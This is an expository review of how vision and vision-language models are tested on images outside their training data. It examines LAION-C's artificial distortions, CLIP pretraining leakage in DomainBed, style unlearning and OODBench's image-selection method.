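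A corruption that is common on the web can also be hard for a web-trained model. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a CLIP model averages only 25.7% on ImageNet-C, with 33.5% under JPEG compression and 13.0% under Gaussian noise. In *Back to Source* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026), a vision transformer trained on ImageNet scored 49.8% at the highest corruption strength. This gap does not show that web training is worse, because the two models may differ in size and the two tests in corruption strength. However, CLIP's low scores show that finding blurred pictures in a training set is not enough to explain a high score on blurred pictures.

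Models can become familiar with a corruption through training techniques as well as through web images. Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some techniques raised ImageNet-C scores only because they altered the training images in ways similar to the test corruptions.

### Six artificial distortions

LAION-C starts from 4,368 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, 273 for each of 16 broad classes such as dog, boat, chair and tool. Li and colleagues chose broad classes so that people could take the same test as the models, and removed photographs that showed objects from more than one class. They applied six distortions to each photograph, each at five intensity levels, which produced 131,040 images. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

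| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | What it disrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Patches of other photographs with a similar average colour replace small tiles | Edges and texture, with misleading detail added |
| Vertical Lines | Short, bent vertical strokes replace the image but keep its local colours | Outlines and local detail |
| Glitched | Parts of the image shift sideways and the colour channels move apart | Texture and overall layout |
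| Luminance Checkerboard | Cells in a 14 × 14 grid become alternately lighter and darker | Local brightness, with false edges added |
| Geometric Shapes | Between 150 and 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other shapes cover the image | The view of the object, and the image's colours |
| Stickers | Between 100 and 1,200 small patches of other photographs cover the image | The view of the object, with misleading detail added |

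Li and colleagues picked these six distortions from a larger pool after early tests showed that current models performed well on simpler ones. They set the intensities so that accuracy would fall gradually, until either people or a mid-sized vision transformer did no better than chance at the highest level. At that level, the shapes hide about 93% of the object and the stickers about 92%.

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, some trained only on ImageNet and others trained on large web collections and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. These models give a probability for each ImageNet class, so they averaged the probabilities of the ImageNet classes within each broad class. They also gave 48,000 of the images to two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a written prompt to choose one of the 16 class names.

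Nineteen students took the test in a darkened room. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student classified 600 images, for a total of 11,400 responses. The practice images had different distortions, so the students could not learn the test distortions in advance.

### Scores for models and people

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five intensity levels. EVA and EVA-02 are large vision transformers that learned partly by filling in hidden patches of images. The two CLIP models had further training on ImageNet, so their scores are not zero-shot.

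| Model or observer | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical Lines | Stickers | Geometric Shapes | Luminance Checkerboard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, giant | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 53.4 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02, large | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 40.6 | 76.4 | 93.6 | 66.8 |
| OpenAI CLIP, large | 52.6 | 68.2 | 49.8 | 22.4 | 55.4 | 98.6 | 57.8 |
| LAION CLIP, huge | 45.2 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 24.6 | 64.4 | 88.2 | 57.3 |
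| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 36.5 | 54.2 | 80.1 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 38.1 | 60.9 | 84.4 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 7.0 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 19.9 |
| Best human observer | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 35.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
| Average human observer | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 29.1 | 34.3 | 53.1 | 47.0 |

The best models and the best people scored similarly on Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched. The best models were well ahead on the other three distortions, including by about 41 points on Geometric Shapes and 35 on Luminance Checkerboard. Li and colleagues call this a paradigm shift because people had clearly outperformed models in similar experiments a few years earlier.

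The "best human observer" row combines the best result for each distortion. These results probably come from more than one person, since each student apparently saw only two of the six distortions. That would mean only about six people saw each distortion, and a larger group might have included someone better. Li and colleagues also chose the best of 58 models, though the gaps on the last three distortions are too large for that choice to explain.

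Li and colleagues suggest that EVA may score highly on Stickers and Geometric Shapes because it was trained to fill in hidden patches of images, which should help it recognise partly hidden objects. If they are right, a distortion can be rare on the web and still resemble something in the model's training. This training cannot be the whole reason for the high scores, because a large BEiT v2 model, which also learns from partly hidden images, scored 43.8% on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

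### Evidence that the distortions are new

Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is. One is that their visual search easily found images like those in ImageNet-C. They do not describe a matching search for their own distortions, and rely mainly on how artificial these look. That is convincing for Vertical Lines, but less so for Mosaic and Glitched, because photomosaics and glitch art are both established kinds of web image. Their code for Glitched was inspired by a public tool that anyone could have used to make such pictures.

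They also argue that if models handle one test almost perfectly and struggle with another, the second is probably further from the models' training data. On a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes as LAION-C, average accuracy stayed close to or above 60%, while on LAION-C it was much lower and varied more between models.

But a test can be hard even when its images are familiar. The ImageNet-trained transformer in *Back to Source* scored 49.8% on ImageNet-C at the highest strength and 16.2% on LAION-C's distortions at the middle strength. It had not been trained on a web-scale dataset that could have made ImageNet-C's corruptions familiar, so most of the gap must come from LAION-C's difficulty. Li and colleagues also made the test hard by choosing distortions that challenged current models and raising the intensity until accuracy fell to chance. Adding enough noise to any photographs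 would also reduce accuracy to chance, no matter how common noise is on the web.

It would be fairer to argue from difficulty by comparing web-trained models with ImageNet-trained ones. If web images help with ImageNet-C but not with LAION-C, the web-trained models should have a smaller advantage on LAION-C. In published results, a base-size transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K scored 47.1% on LAION-C, while one pretrained on two billion LAION images scored 36.4%. Pretraining on LAION gave no obvious advantage, as one would expect if LAION contains few of the distortions in LAION-C. However, the second model divides images into larger patches, which could also have lowered its score.

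### Measuring distance with FID

The third argument uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure that researchers developed to compare generated images with real ones. It compares the average embeddings of two collections and the ways the numbers in the embeddings vary together:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average embeddings of the two collections, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If each embedding is a single number, the FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, suppose one collection has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The FID is then (3 − 0)² + (2 − 1)² = 10. Two collections with the same averages and covariances have an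 FID of 0.

Li and colleagues computed the FID from a CLIP model's embeddings. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, so by this measure LAION-C is clearly further from LAION.

FID compares whole collections, though, and does not measure how rare their images are. A test set made by copying every banana photograph in LAION would have a large FID from LAION, because most of LAION doesn't show bananas, yet every test image would also be in the training data. A nearest-neighbour search like the one by Mayilvahanan and colleagues would be a better way to check whether LAION contains pictures similar to the distorted ones.

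The choice of objects also contributes to both scores, since ImageNet's photographs differ from LAION's even without the distortions. A score for the undistorted photographs would show how much of the 40 or the 70 comes from the distortions. The CLIP encoder may also produce unusual numbers for images it cannot recognise, in which case FID partly measures difficulty again.

### What fine-tuning adds

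A distortion could also make an image impossible to recognise, in which case a low score would not be evidence of poor generalisation. To rule this out, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model listed above as "LAION CLIP, huge" on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with LAION-C's distortions. The table gives its accuracy in percent on the test images.

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
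| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Most of the images therefore still contain enough information to identify the object, though not necessarily the information a person would use. For the strongest version of Vertical Lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The breakdown by intensity is less reliable for Stickers and Geometric Shapes because the paper's figures for them do not match its averages.

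Li and colleagues present this experiment as a check that the test is solvable, but it is also some of their best evidence that the distortions were unfamiliar. Further training on Vertical Lines raised the model's accuracy by 42 points, which should not have happened if LAION had already provided plenty of useful examples. The small gain on Luminance Checkerboard is ambiguous, since LAION may have included similar lighting or the distortion may be easy for the model.

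### Whether models and people make the same mistakes

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on different images. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, written κ, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced for comparing networks with people. It counts how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same image, and corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

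κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

p_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

where p_obs is the observed rate of agreement, and a and b are the two observers' accuracies. Suppose a person is right on 60% of images and a model on 80%. By chance they would agree on 0.48 + 0.08 = 56% of images. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.14 / 0.44, or about 0.32. A value of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance predicts.

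For κ between models and people on LAION-C, the paper's text gives a range of about 0 to 0.4, while the caption of its plot gives 0.15 to 0.45. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have become more accurate without becoming more like people, and that models and people use different strategies.

A low κ is hard to interpret when one observer is much more accurate than the other, because, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, a mismatch in accuracy limits how high κ can go. On Luminance Checkerboard, the large OpenAI CLIP model scored 98.6% and the average person scored 53.1%. Even if the model was right on every image that people got right, κ could not exceed about 0.03 there. Over all six distortions, the maximum κ for EVA and the average person is about 0.60, so a value of 0.4 looks less low.

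LAION-C also has no human baseline for κ. Only one person saw each distorted image, so it is unclear how much two people would agree. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing 45 models with a panel of ten people. Klein and colleagues found that sampling error leaves the 95% confidence interval for κ about 0.2 wide even with 400 images. When they reanalysed earlier experiments, the general gap between people and machines remained, but many differences between models were not statistically significant.

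Agreement between models and people can also change with the strength of a distortion. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) ranks distorted images by how much people's accuracy on them differs from their accuracy on undistorted images. Vision transformers agreed with people more than convolutional networks did when this difference was small, but less when it was large. Averaging over LAION-C's five intensities could hide such a reversal.

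The results on Stickers are stronger evidence of different strategies. Some models beat people even when stickers hid nearly all the object. Li and colleagues suspect that these models used the visible background. A patch of water, for example, makes "boat" a good guess. They find this success reassuring and call the models' strategies superhuman. But a model that relies on water to recognise boats may fail on a boat in a garage, just as one that relies on grass may fail on a cow in the desert. LAION-C would not expose this weakness because its photographs keep their original backgrounds.

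### Later results and new artistic styles

Later work with LAION-C has mainly studied test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to unlabelled test images as they arrive. *Back to Source* keeps the trained network fixed and adds eight learned vectors to its input. It updates these vectors on each batch of 64 images so that the averages and spreads of the network's internal features move back towards those for ordinary ImageNet photographs.

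This adaptation raised the ImageNet-trained transformer's accuracy on LAION-C from 16.2% to 26.3%, so part of the failure came from a shift that the model could correct without labels. These scores are much lower than those in Li and colleagues' tables, but they cover only the middle intensity and apparently use all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 16. Accuracy after adaptation also differs from accuracy on an unfamiliar distortion, because the model has already adjusted to it. Neither study tested a leading general-purpose model from 2026, so the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

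The same adaptation method raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by only 2.9 points, from 46.6% to 49.5%, and on ImageNet-R by 3.8 points. Progress on artificial distortions may therefore not carry over to drawings. A distorted photograph of a violin still contains pieces of a real violin, while a drawing may change its proportions and leave out its texture. Taori and colleagues found only a weak link between robustness to artificial corruptions and robustness to new photographs, and the link to new artistic styles could be weaker still. Even the two sets of distortions, LAION-C and ImageNet-C, rank models somewhat differently. Their rankings of 40 models had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so about one pair of models in six changed order.

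LAION-C largely avoids the domain contamination that affects ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. A similar test of generalisation to new styles would require someone to invent a drawing style and produce thousands of pictures in it.

### How publication can end a test's novelty

Li and colleagues published LAION-C's images and code, and asked others not to train on them except for analysis. In their own experiment, fine-tuning on the distortions raised average accuracy from about 57% to 88%. A developer could train on the distortions without using the test images, because the code can apply them to any photograph, and a search of the training data for copies of the test images would then find nothing.

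Researchers already train models on ImageNet-C's corruptions. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) trains one version of its adaptation method on all 15 standard corruptions and tests it on four others. Accuracy on those four is a fair measure of generalisation, but accuracy on the original 15 would no longer be. When a developer keeps the training data secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a model has been trained on a test's corruptions. A high LAION-C score from a model trained after the test's release is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than the same score from an earlier model.

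To keep images out of training sets, test makers can also keep part of the test secret, as the organisers of the ImageNet challenge did when they withheld the labels of its test photographs and scored entries themselves. This prevents training on the answers, but other researchers cannot check the labels for mistakes. Keeping the images themselves secret is also difficult when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the tester has to send the images to the developer.

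Another option is to use images taken after the training set was collected, as Miller and colleagues did with satellite images. This ensures that the training set contains no copies of the test images, but it may still contain similar ones, since a new photograph can look much like an older one.

Commissioned photographs, like those in ObjectNet, give test makers more control over content. But ObjectNet's photographs have been public for years, and replacing them would require more photography.

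Computer-drawn images are easier to replace. *SPHINX* (2025) builds visual puzzles from 25 kinds of shape and pattern, and its software can vary their geometry, appearance and layout to produce new examples. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) uses a program to redraw 25 well-known illusions, along with a reversed version of each and a version without the elements that cause the illusion. For 13 of the illusions, the reversal moves the effect to the other side, for example from one line to another. These reversals can expose a model that has memorised the usual answer from a textbook picture. But the illusions themselves are still familiar, and a developer with the same software could generate millions of new drawings of them for training.

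## Testing pretrained models whose training data cannot be changed

Artificial distortions can test whether a pretrained model generalises, but only until developers start training on them. Researchers can also keep the familiar test images and fine-tune the model on some styles before testing it on another, measure how well it already handled each test image, or try to make it forget a style. In each case, the model has probably trained on the test styles before the experiment begins.

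### A held-out style is not necessarily an unseen one

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, the usual benchmark for domain generalisation, in 2020. PACS, one of its datasets, has 9,991 images of seven classes in four styles: paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Researchers fine-tune a pretrained network on labelled images in three of the styles and measure its accuracy on the fourth. They repeat this, holding out each style in turn, and average the results.

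Even when sketches are held out of fine-tuning, a model may have seen them in pretraining. This mattered little when the starting network had been trained on ImageNet's photographs, but many recent methods start from CLIP, which was trained on images from across the web. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) searched LAION-400M, a public dataset used to train open versions of CLIP, for images resembling DomainBed's test images and found some exact copies.

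Accuracy without fine-tuning also shows how much pretraining contributes. An OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M averages 71.5% zero-shot over five DomainBed datasets, but 65.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on styles other than the one tested. A ResNet-50 with no pretraining averages only 28.0%, compared with 73.6% for OpenCLIP with the same fine-tuning method. The two networks also differ in architecture, but such a large gap suggests that most of the accuracy on the "unseen" style comes from pretraining.

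One remedy is to change which pretraining the benchmark allows. Yu, Zhang and colleagues proposed this in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024), but later papers describe the proposal in different ways. Teterwak and colleagues say it recommends self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels and so cannot leak them. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* describes it as training from scratch, without web-scale pretraining. Self-supervised pretraining on web images could still include sketches. Training from scratch would exclude them, but it would reveal little about CLIP.

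### Similarity to a training image and alignment with the right label

Teterwak and colleagues kept CLIP as the starting point and looked for a way to predict which test images it would get right after fine-tuning. They compared two scores, both calculated before fine-tuning. The first is the nearest-neighbour similarity that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used for pruning:

perceptual similarity = cos(f(I), f(I_k))

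Here cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, f is CLIP's image encoder, I is the test image and I_k is its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M. The second score compares the image with the name of its correct class:

alignment = cos(f(I), g(T))

where g is CLIP's text encoder and T is a phrase such as "A photo of a horse".

They then fine-tuned the model with a recent method called VL2V-SD and recorded whether it labelled each held-out image correctly. They sorted the images into bins by score and calculated the accuracy in each bin. Accuracy rose only gently with perceptual similarity, but it rose from almost zero in the lowest alignment bins to nearly 100% in the highest.

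Dividing the images into two groups gave a similar result. Across the five datasets, accuracy averaged 76.2% for images with a perceptual similarity above 0.86 and 69.9% for those below it. When the researchers divided the images by alignment instead, the gap was 24 to 29 percentage points, depending on the fine-tuning method. The two cut-offs may split the images in different proportions, so the gaps are only roughly comparable.

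One explanation is that some captions don't name the object in the image. A web cartoon of a horse may closely resemble a test image, but if its caption reads "free printable card", CLIP learns nothing from it about the word "horse". In support of this, Teterwak and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy and similarity to the fine-tuning images in OfficeHome, a dataset of household and office objects. Those images have class labels, so a model is more likely to learn the right name from a similar image.

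Alignment also has a built-in advantage as a predictor, because CLIP uses the same comparison to classify images. A high score often means the model was already right before fine-tuning, and many of the fine-tuning methods are designed to keep the model close to its original state.

### In-pretraining and out-of-pretraining images

Very low alignment can also mean that the label is wrong. To find out how often, Teterwak and colleagues checked random samples of up to 100 images from each dataset in score intervals of 0.05, up to 0.20. Among images scoring between 0.10 and 0.15, the share with wrong labels ranged from 5% in PACS to 34% in TerraIncognita (wildlife-camera pictures). They discarded all images below 0.15, which removed 12.4% of VLCS (photographs from four older collections), 7.6% of DomainNet and at most 3.1% of the other datasets. They also discarded the few images above 0.40,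 because many of these contained the class name as text.

This cleaning removed many correctly labelled images, probably including some of the hardest. It also left some wrong labels in place. Between 0.15 and 0.20, 23% of the sampled TerraIncognita labels and 11% of the DomainNet labels were wrong.

The researchers split the remaining images at an alignment of 0.21, where accuracy began to rise sharply, though they acknowledge that this choice is somewhat subjective. They call the images above the threshold "in-pretraining" and those below it "out-of-pretraining".

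The table gives average accuracy in percent over the five datasets. All the models started from the same OpenCLIP network. The last model trained on 80% of the images from every style, including the test style, and the researchers tested it on the other 20%.

| Method | What it does | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | No fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
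| ERM | Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | Matches feature statistics across training styles | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| SAGM | Seeks solutions that tolerate small parameter changes | 73.2 | 46.9 | 67.3 |
| LP-FT | Trains a final layer before the whole network | 72.0 | 47.7 | 66.3 |
| SWAD | Averages parameters over a selected part of training | 78.6 | 51.1 | 72.2 |
| Attention tuning | Changes only the attention layers | 78.4 | 51.8 | 72.7 |
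| MPA | Averages parameters after an initial period | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| MIRO | Keeps internal features close to CLIP's | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| VL2V-SD | Trains the model to reproduce a mix of CLIP's image and text outputs | 81.6 | 53.7 | 74.9 |
| CLIPood | Averages parameters with CLIP's and uses its text encoder | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| MIRO + MPA | Combines the two methods | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
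| Target-trained model | Trains on the test style as well | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit what CLIP learned in pretraining and do not learn new features that generalise. CLIPood has the highest accuracy over all images, but on out-of-pretraining images it does no better than a combination of two older methods.

Fine-tuning with CLIPood does improve on the zero-shot model, though, by 9.0 points on out-of-pretraining images and by 5.7 on in-pretraining images. On the out-of-pretraining part of PACS, CLIPood corrected 62 of the 160 images that the zero-shot model had got wrong and misclassified only 15 of the 905 that the zero-shot model had got right. On the in-pretraining part, it corrected 70 images and misclassified 179 that the zero-shot model had got right.

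The target-trained model has trained on the test style, so it helps to separate poor generalisation from difficult images. Its accuracy falls by 15.2 points from in-pretraining to out-of-pretraining images, more than half of CLIPood's 27.6-point drop. TerraIncognita accounts for much of the remaining 12.4 points. On its out-of-pretraining images, CLIPood scores 19.9% and the target-trained model 83.2%. Without TerraIncognita, CLIPood trails the target-trained model by only 0.4 points on in-pretraining images and 7.6 on out-of-pretraining ones.

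The images in the two groups often differ in ways other than the style or exposure that the group names suggest. In most of the datasets, alignment was lower when the object was small. Out-of-pretraining pictures of cars, for instance, often showed historical buildings. Pictures labelled "person" dominate the out-of-pretraining parts of PACS and VLCS, perhaps because captions seldom use that word. CLIP can also label an image correctly despite low alignment, as long as every other class name scores lower. The zero-shot model correctly labelled 85% of the out-of-pretraining images in PACS.

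### Making a model forget a style

Unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular training data without retraining the model from scratch. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* uses it to approximate a CLIP model that never saw images like DomainNet's. The procedure trains the model on two tasks at once:

- CLIP continues its usual training on 595,000 web images with captions, to preserve its general abilities.
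- A small classifier attached to the image encoder learns to tell DomainNet images from random noise, while the encoder's parameters change in the direction that increases the classifier's errors.

If the second task succeeds, the encoder's output for a DomainNet image becomes indistinguishable from its output for noise. The paper also fine-tunes CLIP on the captioned images alone, which shows how much of any change comes from that training. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent.

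| Test images | Original CLIP | After training on captions | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet paintings | 54.4 | 53.9 | 47.0 |
| DomainNet infographics | 41.6 | 41.0 | 34.0 |
| DomainNet doodles | 12.1 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet | 54.2 | 52.0 | 48.8 |
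| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 59.7 | 56.8 | 52.7 |
| Average of 33 other datasets | 51.1 | 49.7 | 45.5 |

The paper infers from these drops in accuracy that the model forgot a style, but they show only that it got worse at DomainNet. Compared with the model trained only on captions, accuracy fell by 11.7 points on DomainNet's sketches but by only 0.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. A model that had lost its knowledge of sketches should have done much worse on both. Accuracy on DomainNet's photographs also fell, by 7.4 points, because the procedure targets the whole dataset.

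The paper next fine-tunes the unlearned model on ImageNet with several existing methods and finds that they do poorly on the more unusual datasets. It treats this as evidence both that unlearning worked and that the methods struggle on unseen styles. The second conclusion requires independent evidence that unlearning worked. The paper's own method, CLIP-DCA, does better, reaching 62.2% on ImageNet-R. But CLIP-DCA also trains on 4,096 computer-generated images in 512 styles, including pixel art, so this score does not measure generalisation from photographs alone.

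Kawamura, Goto and colleagues (2025) explain in *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* that forgetting one style is difficult because CLIP's internal features for different styles overlap heavily, so a change that lowers accuracy on one style tends to affect the others. Their method pushes the features of different styles apart and trains CLIP to give every class the same probability when an image is in the unwanted style. On a smaller version of DomainNet with four styles, the error rate on one forgotten style reached 73.1%, while accuracy on the other three was 78.3%. A simpler method kept accuracy on the other styles at 85.2%, but its error rate on the forgotten style was only 49.4%.

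A high error rate on the forgotten style suits the intended application, such as a driving system that should ignore a car drawn on a billboard. It is the wrong target for simulating a model that never saw the style, because such a model could still recognise some drawings from what it learned about photographs. When Kawamura and colleagues treated ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch as two styles and made CLIP forget one of them, its accuracy on the forgotten style averaged 3.3%. By comparison, a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scored 25.2% on ImageNet-Sketch in tests by Radford and colleagues.

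Kawamura and colleagues distinguish this approximate unlearning from exact unlearning, which has to match the result of retraining without the unwanted data. Researchers could use the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues released to test how close an approximate method comes to retraining. They could use the method to make the CLIP model trained on a random LAION sample unlearn renditions, then compare it, style by style, with the model trained only on photographs. Until someone makes such a comparison, the accuracy of an unlearned model is weak evidence of how accurate a model trained without the style would be.

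### Using other models to select difficult images

*OODBench* tests large vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They include GPT-4o and Gemini, two models that Li and colleagues also tested on artificial distortions. The benchmark takes everyday and street scenes from four public datasets whose annotators had already listed the objects in each image. CLIP and BLIP-2 then act as scoring models and calculate how well each listed object c fits its image x. A scoring model flags the pair if either condition holds:

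S(x, c) < 0.05

S(x, c) < the highest score of any other category for x

Pairs flagged by both scoring models go into a "hard" set, and those flagged by only one go into a "simple" set. People check a sample of the results. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no samples, 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard. Some questions ask whether an image contains an object and others ask whether it does not, so a model that always answers "yes" gains no advantage.

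If a photograph shows a bus, a driver and a bicycle, only one can have the highest score unless there is a tie, so the second condition flags at least the other two. This partly reflects the paper's definition of out-of-distribution, which includes objects marginal to the scene as well as objects in unusual forms.

The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the ten models tested. Guessing would score 50%.

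| Model | Unflagged pairs | Simple set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| InternVL2.5, 8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |

All ten models scored between 22 and 33 points lower on the hard set than on the unflagged pairs. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may not represent current systems. A prompt to work step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set to 73.5% and InternVL2.5's to 67.1%, which suggests that some mistakes did not come from an inability to recognise the object.

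*OODBench* bases its claim about training overlap on 50 open models trained on images from COCO, one of the four datasets. It applied its selection rule to COCO's training images, then checked whether the text attached to each image in a model's training data mentioned the flagged object. For 49 of the 50 models, the upper confidence limit on this overlap was at most 5%. With a stricter limit of 2%, only 27 models passed, and the lower bound on the share of similar models that would pass fell from about 89% to 39%. Many of the 50 models belong to the same families, so the effective sample size is smaller than 50.

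This check shows that the training text seldom named the flagged objects in those images, but the images themselves may still have been familiar to the models. The benchmark's COCO pictures come from COCO's validation set, so they resemble pictures that the 50 models trained on. In the paper's statistical comparison, the flagged pairs from COCO's training and validation sets barely differed.

### The objection that the selection is circular

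If researchers choose images because a model fails on them, the model's low score on those images proves little. ImageNet-A had this problem for networks similar to the ResNet-50 used to build it. The alignment score is close to CLIP's own classification rule, and one of the two conditions in *OODBench* flags an object whenever the scoring model gives another category a higher score.

The choice of two scoring models makes the objection stronger for *OODBench*. The tested models were less accurate on images selected by two scoring models than on those selected by one, and most were somewhat more accurate with three than with two. The paper interprets the low accuracy with two as a sign that those images were closest to being truly out-of-distribution. It also uses the fall in accuracy as its main evidence that the images are out-of-distribution for GPT-4o and Gemini, whose training data are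 secret, but images that are merely difficult would cause the same fall.

Teterwak and colleagues give a partial answer by measuring alignment before fine-tuning and accuracy after it. They found that fine-tuning on other styles often did not correct the early failures.

Testing models that played no part in selecting the images also helps. GPT-4o lost 27 points on the hard set, although CLIP and BLIP-2 had chosen the images. When *OODBench* tried other pairs of scoring models on COCO, the accuracy of four tested models changed by at most 2.2 points. DINOv2 scored 87.4% on the in-pretraining images of OfficeHome and 58.9% on the out-of-pretraining ones, although the split was based on OpenCLIP's scores. These results rule out a quirk of one scoring model as the cause of the drops, but small objects, wrong labels or other difficulties that affect every model could still explain them.

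As with LAION-C, a model trained on similar images can help to rule those out. Teterwak and colleagues' target-trained model does this, and its score of 83.2% on TerraIncognita's out-of-pretraining images is their best evidence of a real failure to generalise. The published tests of *OODBench* include no such model, but its makers already have a set of flagged pairs from COCO's training images and could fine-tune a model on them, then test it on the benchmark.

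### "Not learned" and "not seen"

Even a selection free of circularity would not show what a model had seen. Whether the training set contained similar images and whether the model learned to connect them with the right word are separate matters:

| | High alignment | Low alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Similar images in training | The model probably learned from them | Seen but not learned, perhaps because captions left out the object |
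| No similar images in training | The model generalised to something unseen | Neither seen nor learned |

The split applies a threshold to alignment, or how strongly CLIP matches an image with its label, but a claim about OOD generalisation concerns images unlike those in the pretraining data. Suppose CLIP has never trained on a sketch of a saxophone but matches one strongly with the word "saxophone". CLIP has generalised successfully, yet the split would label the sketch "in-pretraining". Because the out-of-pretraining group leaves out such successes, a low score on it cannot show that CLIP generalises poorly. The group is better suited to testing whether fine-tuning can teach CLIP what pretraining did not.

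Finding cases where a model generalised successfully requires both scores. Teterwak and colleagues averaged perceptual similarity and alignment and found that the average predicted accuracy no better than alignment alone. Researchers could instead use similarity to select test images with no close neighbour in the training set, then use alignment to check how many of them the model matches to the right name. They could do this for OpenCLIP because its training set, LAION, is public. If a model's training data is secret, they could still measure alignment with access to its embeddings, but they would not know which images it had seen.
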